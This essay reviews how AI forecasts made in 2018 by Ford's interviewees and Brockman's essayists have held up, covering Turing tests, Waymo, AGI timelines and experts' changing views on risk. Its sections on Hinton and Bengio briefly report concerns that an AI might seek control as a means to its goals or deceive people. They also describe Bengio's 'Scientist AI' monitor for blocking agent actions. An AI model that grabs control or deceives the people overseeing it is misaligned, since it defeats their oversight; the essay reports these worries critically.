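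Longer tests have given mixed results. Jones and Bergen repeated theirs with 205 new people and 15 minutes of conversation, and GPT-5 won 59 percent of the time. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, because participants in the unlimited test needed more than five minutes to decide. The 15-minute result makes this less convincing, but Ford had a two-hour test in mind, which gives a judge many more chances to catch a contradiction.

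Programs are also less likely to pass as human in speech than in typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking program to be human 38 percent of the time and real people 87 percent of the time. Ford didn't specify typing or speech, though his fictional examples all speak.

The closest match to Ford's test is Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions by the end of 2029.

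Nobody seems to have published a result from a test like this. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting website Metaculus, and in October 2025 the 525 forecasters who had answered put the chance at 85 percent. Another group of Metaculus forecasters, answering *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), expected a machine to pass a similarly demanding test in May 2029. If those estimates are even roughly right, Hinton's "very small" was much too low, although his forecast hasn't yet been proved wrong.

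### Self-driving cars and roadworks

Russell told Ford that we would be lucky to have practical self-driving cars within five years (by 2023), and named roadworks as a hard case (pp. 46–47).

Whether practical self-driving cars existed by then depends on what "practical" means. Russell was a little too cautious about taxis. Before his five years were up, Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's report *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But he was right about cars for everyone, since people still couldn't buy a driverless car by 2023, and even in 2026 no car can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions.

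The taxis have a good safety record. IIHS compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The difference was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 percent, and in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than people, though on few miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's own figure for injury crashes, which is almost the same and covers more than five times as many miles.

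Waymo added freeways later, and Russell's hard case caused trouble there. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) reported that the rides began in November 2025. Waymo stopped them in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June, Waymo told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It changed the software and returned to freeways.

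On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the state's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on ordinary streets continued.

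Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the car incidents were largely isolated. The IIHS data can't show how dangerous the freeway service was, because they end in 2024, before the public could take freeway rides. Russell's example has held up very well, though. Roadworks change a road's layout overnight and rely on cones, signs and people waving. Eight years after the interview, Waymo's cars still couldn't handle them reliably, even with a fix designed for the purpose.

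### Brooks marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018, a few weeks before Ford began his interviews, Brooks published a long list of dated forecasts on his blog and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have "held up pretty well" and that he was a little too optimistic overall.

Much of that success comes from how he worded the forecasts. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if the technology arrives early. A forecast that elderly people won't have robots to help them wash and get out of bed before 2028 will come true even if nobody ever builds one. Brooks could reply that in 2018 companies were promising many of these things within two or three years, so contradicting them took some courage. He has also left his original dates unchanged, which helps readers.

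Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is his hardest to defend. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. On an ordinary reading, Waymo achieved this about ten years sooner. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, in which a company seems to have delivered something but people are helping behind the scenes. He says Waymo uses customer agents, remote staff who can give a car commands, and gig workers who do things like shut a door that a passenger left open.

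A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 supports Brooks. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but they sometimes needed a person to confirm what to do, and they sent so many requests at once that stopped cars blocked intersections. They clearly depended on people more than passengers could see. But a passenger who crosses the city with nobody in the driver's seat has had most of what Brooks said would take until 2032. Brooks is also inconsistent. He agreed to count Waymo's service as driverless when he marked another forecast, that such taxis wouldn't reach 50 large cities before 2028, which looks likely to prove right. If he counted the service the same way for the 2032 forecast, he would have to mark that forecast wrong.

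Brooks also gives himself credit for expecting the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and for saying that someone had already written the key paper. He identifies the big thing as large language models and the paper as the one that introduced the transformer in 2017, but admits he had no idea in 2018 that it would be language models. His timing was good, but his table in *House Cleaning* shows that he had forecast something "beyond deep learning", and large language models are a form of deep learning. He had also expected the popular press to be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, but the era continued regardless of what the press printed.

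In his table, Brooks predicted that by 2025 companies might deploy a conversational program that kept track of a long context and didn't easily fall into repetitive patterns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so he was roughly right, or a little slow. He didn't expect AGI until 2200, so he can't have thought that good conversation was much of a sign of it. He expected other abilities to take longer. He put a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does beyond 2050. Nothing since 2018 contradicts those dates.

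### Kurzweil's dates and a few others

Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI has hardly changed. He told Ford that in a 1989 book he had predicted it for 2029, give or take a decade or so, and that in 1999 he settled on 2029 exactly. He gave Ford the same date, and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil told Ford that expert opinion had moved closer to his own forecast. At a Stanford conference about his 1999 prediction, he said, most attendees thought human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and about a quarter said it would never happen. The consensus at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006 was about 50 years, and by 2018 it was 20 to 30 years, which he said made him "only slightly" more optimistic than his colleagues. Most of the surveys Ford cites are roughly in line with Kurzweil, with dates clustering between 2040 and 2050. Some newer ones, such as the 2016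 survey by Grace and colleagues, gave dates in the 2060s, and the median in Ford's own poll was 2093.

He also told Ford that a program that grasped all the implications of language could acquire its knowledge of the world by reading what was already online. This is a fair description of how developers later trained language models, except that the models gained understanding and knowledge at the same time, rather than understanding first.

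His other dates are bolder, and most of them are not due yet. The table adds two forecasts by other interviewees.

| Forecast | Who | Due | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI will not arrive "in the next few years" | Bengio | Early 2020s | Right |
| Most AI programs will stop being black boxes | Hassabis | About 2028 | Open, but researchers still can't explain most of what large models do |
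| Diligent people will gain more than a year of life expectancy each year | Kurzweil | About 2028 | Open, with no sign of it in the population |
| Tiny robots will connect people's brains to computers | Kurzweil | 2030s | Open |
| People will have multiplied their intelligence a billion times | Kurzweil | 2045 | Open |

*Possible Minds* has far fewer forecasts to check, because Brockman didn't ask his essayists for dates. Wilczek, for example, expected natural intelligence to lose its remaining advantages, but he gave no year by which this would happen.

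### How expectations moved

AI researchers' forecasts hardly changed for several years after Ford's book, then moved much earlier. When AI Impacts repeated Grace and colleagues' question about tasks in 2022, researchers gave a 50 percent chance by 2060, compared with about 2061 in the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 survey put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey a year before. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys.

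This brought the experts' forecast closer to Kurzweil's and further from that of Ford's group, whose median was now 46 years later than the survey's. But the answers still depended on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every *occupation*, the 2023 answer was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than in 2022 but 69 years later than the 2047 answer about tasks. It would therefore be unwise to treat 2047 as the date when experts expect AGI.

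Most of the shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked were too cautious. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026, but it was 94 percent by September.

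Revenue and test scores aren't AGI, and people who were too cautious about the next 18 months could still be too hopeful about the next 20 years. But Todd's result weakens a common defense of the late dates in Ford's poll, that experienced researchers know how often their field disappoints people. Over this period, people who expected disappointment made less accurate forecasts than the company leaders, who had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

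### Whether AGI has already arrived

Ford defined AGI by reference to fictional machines that could pass the Turing test, including Mr. Data and the main computer of the *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*. In his interview with Hinton, he also described AGI as an AI that can reason in a general way, like a human.

The best case that AGI exists starts with the *Enterprise*'s computer, which has no body but answers the crew's questions and manages the ship's systems on command. In some ways, the models of 2026 can do more. One model can hold a conversation, translate, write out the solution to a physics problem and complete a software task that would take a person a day. A model has proved a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove for years. With the right instructions, models pass the Turing test in Jones and Bergen's experiments, even in the longest conversations tested. Ford's definition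 doesn't require a system to learn as children do, be conscious or have hands. If he had shown his interviewees such a system in 2018, many would probably have agreed that it met his definition.

The best argument that current models are not AGI is that they generally don't keep learning from experience, which is surely part of thinking. Mr. Data, the android in Star Trek, remembers his years on the ship and is better at his job because of them. Developers generally still fix a model's weights before releasing it, so it doesn't retain what it works out in use unless it keeps notes. Brooks had this in mind in 2018 when he predicted that no AI would have "an ongoing existence", even at the level of a mouse, before 2030. Even a brilliant human employee would not get far if they had to start again every morning. Current models also make mistakes on long tasks that a careful person would catch,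 and they need someone to tell them how to seem human. Robots are still poor at ordinary housework, though physical skill arguably isn't part of thinking.

The case against AGI having arrived seems somewhat stronger, because Ford asked for general reasoning "like a human", and people keep learning after they finish school. But that case depends on one large gap, the ability to keep learning. If a developer closed it, the skeptics' remaining objections would be mostly about manual skill and reliability.

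Hinton told Ford that the question was badly framed. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while they were still much worse at others, and he didn't expect anyone to build a single machine, like Commander Data, that could do everything a person can (p. 87). He was right that progress would be uneven, but wrong to expect reasoning to be a weak point. It is hard to give one year for the arrival of AGI when a machine can prove theorems but can't remember what happened a week ago.

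## Which contributors later changed their minds

Hinton told Ford in 2018 that nuclear war and engineered viruses were bigger threats than superintelligence, and Bengio called the superintelligence scenarios science fiction. In October 2025 both men signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* says the two "have long expressed concern" about AGI, though neither expressed much of it to Ford. Most of the other contributors whose later views are on record kept roughly the same position.

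### Hinton

On 1 May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced in the New York Times that he had left Google after about ten years. The article suggested that he wanted to criticize the company. He corrected this on Twitter the same day, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He told MIT Technology Review that he had also left because he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details.

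Hinton changed his mind shortly before he left Google. For decades he had assumed that neural networks would get better as researchers made them more like the brain. At Google he had been looking for ways to run them on low-power analog hardware, and the work made him notice that ordinary digital computers have the advantage of letting identical copies of a network share what they learn. If a company gives 1,000 copies different text, each copy works out how its weights should change, the computers average the changes, and every copy benefits from what all 1,000 have read. Hinton told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. People can't actually share knowledge this way because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into sentences, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information.

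He also noted that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models had, by his estimate, a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4 seemed to have hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so he concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. Google's PaLM model had also impressed him because it could explain why a joke was funny.

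This is a good argument that digital systems could come to know far more than people do, although it leaves out how much more text they need. It doesn't show that they would do anything harmful with the knowledge. For that, Hinton argues, much as Russell does with his coffee example, that more control would help a system achieve almost any intermediate goal it set for itself.

In May 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. That month he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, "without much confidence". In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He offers such numbers as gut feelings, so the difference between 10 and 20 percent means little.

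He was less sure what to do about it. The campaign group PauseAI quotes him as saying in May 2023 that he now took the existential risk seriously, and that halting work on these systems might therefore be "quite sensible". He went on to say that it was naive to think this would happen. At a conference in August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. That December he told CNN that he was more worried than when he left Google, because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and deceiving people. In early 2026 he told the BBC he was sad that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough.

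### Bengio

Bengio went public first. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, he signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark heads. Hinton did not sign it. After resigning from Google, he explained that he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies in public while he still worked there.

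In August 2023 Bengio wrote on his blog about why AI researchers, including himself, found the danger hard to face. He had known the arguments for years, but human-level AI had seemed far away and the benefits of his research much closer. He also thought that people who are proud of their work don't want to believe it could be harmful. He has said that thinking about his children and grandson made it impossible to go on as before. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive moved about as far as Hinton's. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that researchers had once expected it to take decades or even centuries, and that he and others now thought it could take years or decades.

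The account is unusually candid. If one of the most thoughtful contributors to Ford's book was partly protecting his view of his own work, others probably were too. But the same motive could influence someone who has spent three years warning about AI and would find it painful to be wrong.

After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked Bengio to chair a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. The report summarizes evidence and doesn't recommend policies. It is a poor guide to Bengio's own opinion because it has to represent the views of experts who think a loss of control is implausible and of those who think it likely.

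LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025, is a better guide. It began with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn. It aims to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Developers could use it to screen the actions an ordinary AI agent proposes. The Scientist AI would estimate each action's chance of causing harm and block the action if that chance was above a set limit.

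In 2018 Bengio wanted programs to learn about causes by acting in virtual worlds, so his research has changed as well as his opinions. But someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then taking it, and companies would have good commercial reasons to try. Even so, Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he had become much more optimistic over the past year because he thought a technical solution was possible.

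### What the 45 signed

Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the main American AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

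| | May 2023, extinction | October 2025, superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Architects of Intelligence* (23 people) | 6: Bengio, Hassabis, Hinton, Kurzweil, Manyika, Russell | 3: Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
| *Possible Minds* (25 people) | 5: Dennett, Dragan, Russell, Tallinn, Tegmark | 3: Russell, Tallinn, Wilczek |
| Both books (45 people) | 10 | 5 |

Russell counts once in the bottom row. All these figures are minimums. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 list grew after its release, and Kurzweil seems to have been added late, since his name is missing from a copy saved the next day. The Chris Anderson on that list is the head of TED, not the drone maker who wrote for Brockman. For the 2025 statement, Hardin (2026) names Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wilczek in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and Quinn adds Tallinn in *Apple Co-Founder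 & AI ‘Godfathers’ Call for Superintelligence Pause*. Counting Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized the statement and who defended it in public, would bring the total to six. The institute has counted more than 134,000 signatures, and other contributors may be among them.

In 2023, 26 percent of Ford's interviewees and 20 percent of Brockman's essayists signed, but the difference is too small to mean anything in groups of this size. The first ten people in Ford's book are more useful to look at. Hinton and Kurzweil, the two who were open to the danger but unworried in 2018, both signed. Of the four who were dismissive, only Bengio signed.

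A missing name doesn't show disagreement. Neither Bostrom, who did much to make the subject famous, nor Marcus is among the leading signatories in 2023, but Marcus had signed the March letter asking for a pause. Kurzweil had publicly refused to sign that letter because he thought it too vague to be practical. George Church, the Harvard geneticist who wrote for Brockman, is on neither list in the table, but he and Bengio signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which concerns AI and the life sciences.

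The drop from ten names to five also has more than one explanation. Dennett had died. Hassabis, Kurzweil and Manyika worked for Google when they signed in 2023, and Dragan later joined its AI laboratory. An employee could easily agree that extinction would be bad, but a prohibition would stop something Google was trying to build.

The statement also drew principled objections. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi describes an argument with the policy writer Dean Ball, who didn't see how existing AI research could continue in practice under the proposed ban. Ball also thought that enforcing it worldwide would need a dangerously powerful organization. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Russell told Hardin's institute that it was not a ban "in the usual sense",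 only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", so Ball was entitled to ask how it would work.

The contributors split more clearly in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported it, while LeCun, Li and Ng opposed it. The governor vetoed it that September.

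### Those who were still not worried

LeCun isn't among the leading signatories of the 2023 statement. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was nonsense, and that the models of the day were less intelligent than a cat. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI, because they learn from text and have no reliable model of the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that have one, and his new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

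LeCun has changed his mind about timing, though. In 2018 he told Ford that AGI might take 50 or 100 years, and by October 2024 he was saying several years, if not a decade. This hasn't alarmed him because he expects people to design machines that can only pursue the goals they are given, within fixed limits. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan, and named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important limits. The two men now agree more about what to build than about how worried to be, though neither has shown that it can be built.

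Ng wrote in June 2023 that he didn't see how AI could cause extinction, and went to talk to people who did, including Hinton. They agreed that AI scientists needed to reach something like the consensus that climate scientists have. Ng still thinks fear of AI does more harm than good. In January 2026 he proposed a new test for AGI, in which a judge gives a machine several days of skilled professional work to do on a computer with ordinary office software. He expected systems to fail, and hoped this would reduce the hype he thought was misleading students and investors.

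Brooks mainly objects that people judge machines as they would judge each other. Someone who can write a good essay can usually do many other things, so people assume the same of a program, and in his view they are usually wrong. He made this argument about GPT-4 in 2023 and applied it to companies building humanlike robots in a September 2025 essay. The companies were training robots on videos of people using their hands, he wrote, but video doesn't record touch, and the hand depends on thousands of touch sensors. His argument is strong for hands but weaker for language models, which can now do many of the other things people expect of someone who writes a good essay.

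Gopnik has a more developed theory than she had in 2018. In a 2025 article in *Science*, she and three colleagues argued that large models are ways for people to use what other people have learned, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and are not really intelligent agents. On this view, it makes sense to ask who controls a model and whom it serves, but little sense to ask whether it will take over. Hillis came close to this view in *Possible Minds* when he compared corporations to machines, but he drew a more worrying conclusion. The theory describes chatbots well but is harder to apply to systems that work for hours toward a goal with nobody watching.

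In 2022, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, Pinker set out his doubts again in an exchange on Scott Aaronson's blog. He argued that "general intelligence" isn't a coherent idea, because every kind of intelligence consists of mechanisms suited to particular problems. Aaronson answered that a machine that thought like Einstein, but thousands of times faster, would be superintelligent by any reasonable standard. Aaronson's answer seems right, and it doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence.

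Etzioni told the New York Times in May 2023 that calling existential risk "hypothetical" was putting it politely. He worried more about deception by people. In 2024 he ran TrueMedia, a nonprofit that helped journalists detect faked political images and recordings before the US election.

### Hassabis, Russell, Bostrom, Marcus, Pearl and Dennett

Hassabis still says that people can manage the risk. At Davos in January 2026 he repeated his estimate of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. He also said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He had told Ford that he doubted there was a race, but this condition suggests that he now sees one.

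Russell's views have hardly changed, and he signed all three statements. Bostrom's have changed more than his reputation suggests. In a paper from early 2026, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He argues that everyone alive will die anyway and a superintelligence might cure aging, so people now living could rationally accept a fairly high risk of catastrophe. He still wants developers to pause briefly near the end of development, as he told Ford. The argument deliberately considers only people who already exist. Anyone who cares equally about future generations, as Bostrom did in much of his earlier work, would wait longer.

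Marcus worries about AI without expecting much from language models. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he calls for strict regulation, mostly because of disinformation, unreliable systems and the power of the companies. In October 2025 Marcus, a leading critic of deep learning, and Bengio, one of its inventors, joined Tallinn, Tegmark and others in proposing a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall on their scale and zero on storing long-term memories.

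Pearl made a partial concession in 2023, when he told the magazine of the American Statistical Association that language models can repeat causal knowledge from text written by people who already have causal models of the world.

Dennett became more alarmed in the last year of his life. In *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he called programs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to punish their makers as severely as counterfeiters of money. He feared that nobody would know whom to trust and that democracy would not survive this. The article took the argument of his *Possible Minds* essay further, and signing the extinction statement that same month also took him some way beyond that essay.

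### Ford since the interviews

In *Rule of the Robots* (2021), published between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Ford argues that AI is becoming a utility like electricity and will eventually affect nearly everything. He is more enthusiastic about what AI could do for science and medicine than he was in *Rise of the Robots*, and just as worried about jobs. His chapter on danger covers faked video and audio, autonomous weapons and bias before superintelligence, and ends by calling for regulation. That order is close to his ranking in 2018. By 2021 he had not moved superintelligence up his list, and neither had Hinton or Bengio.

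### Why some of them changed

Hinton and Bengio both said new systems were the main reason they changed their minds, and the timing fits. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and knew as much about them, but he interpreted them differently. Hinton saw a program that understood jokes and might already learn better than a brain, while LeCun saw a fluent program with no grasp of the physical world. Their forecasts for AGI don't explain the whole difference, because LeCun also came to expect it sooner. He and Hinton still disagree about whether it will be easy for engineers to control what they build.

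Hinton changed his mind while he was still at Google, so his leaving explains when he spoke out but not what he believed. Bengio stayed at his university throughout, and LeCun's opinion stayed the same when he left Meta.

Age is a poor explanation for who changed their minds, although Hinton mentioned his own as a reason to retire. In May 2023, Hinton was 75 and Bengio was 59. Brooks, who was 68, and Ng, who was 47, didn't change their minds.

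Social pressure probably affected who spoke up. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by acknowledging that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult, and said it wanted to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. Tallinn had described the same problem in his essay on dissidents. The statement may well have made it easier for others to sign, but Hinton and Bengio, the first two signatories, had already spoken out.

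In 2023, LeCun and Ng accused large AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would hurt smaller competitors, and LeCun named Hassabis among those responsible. Companies do lobby for rules that suit them, but that motive is harder to attribute to Hinton, who had just left his job at one of those companies, or to Bengio, who was asking governments to restrain all of them.
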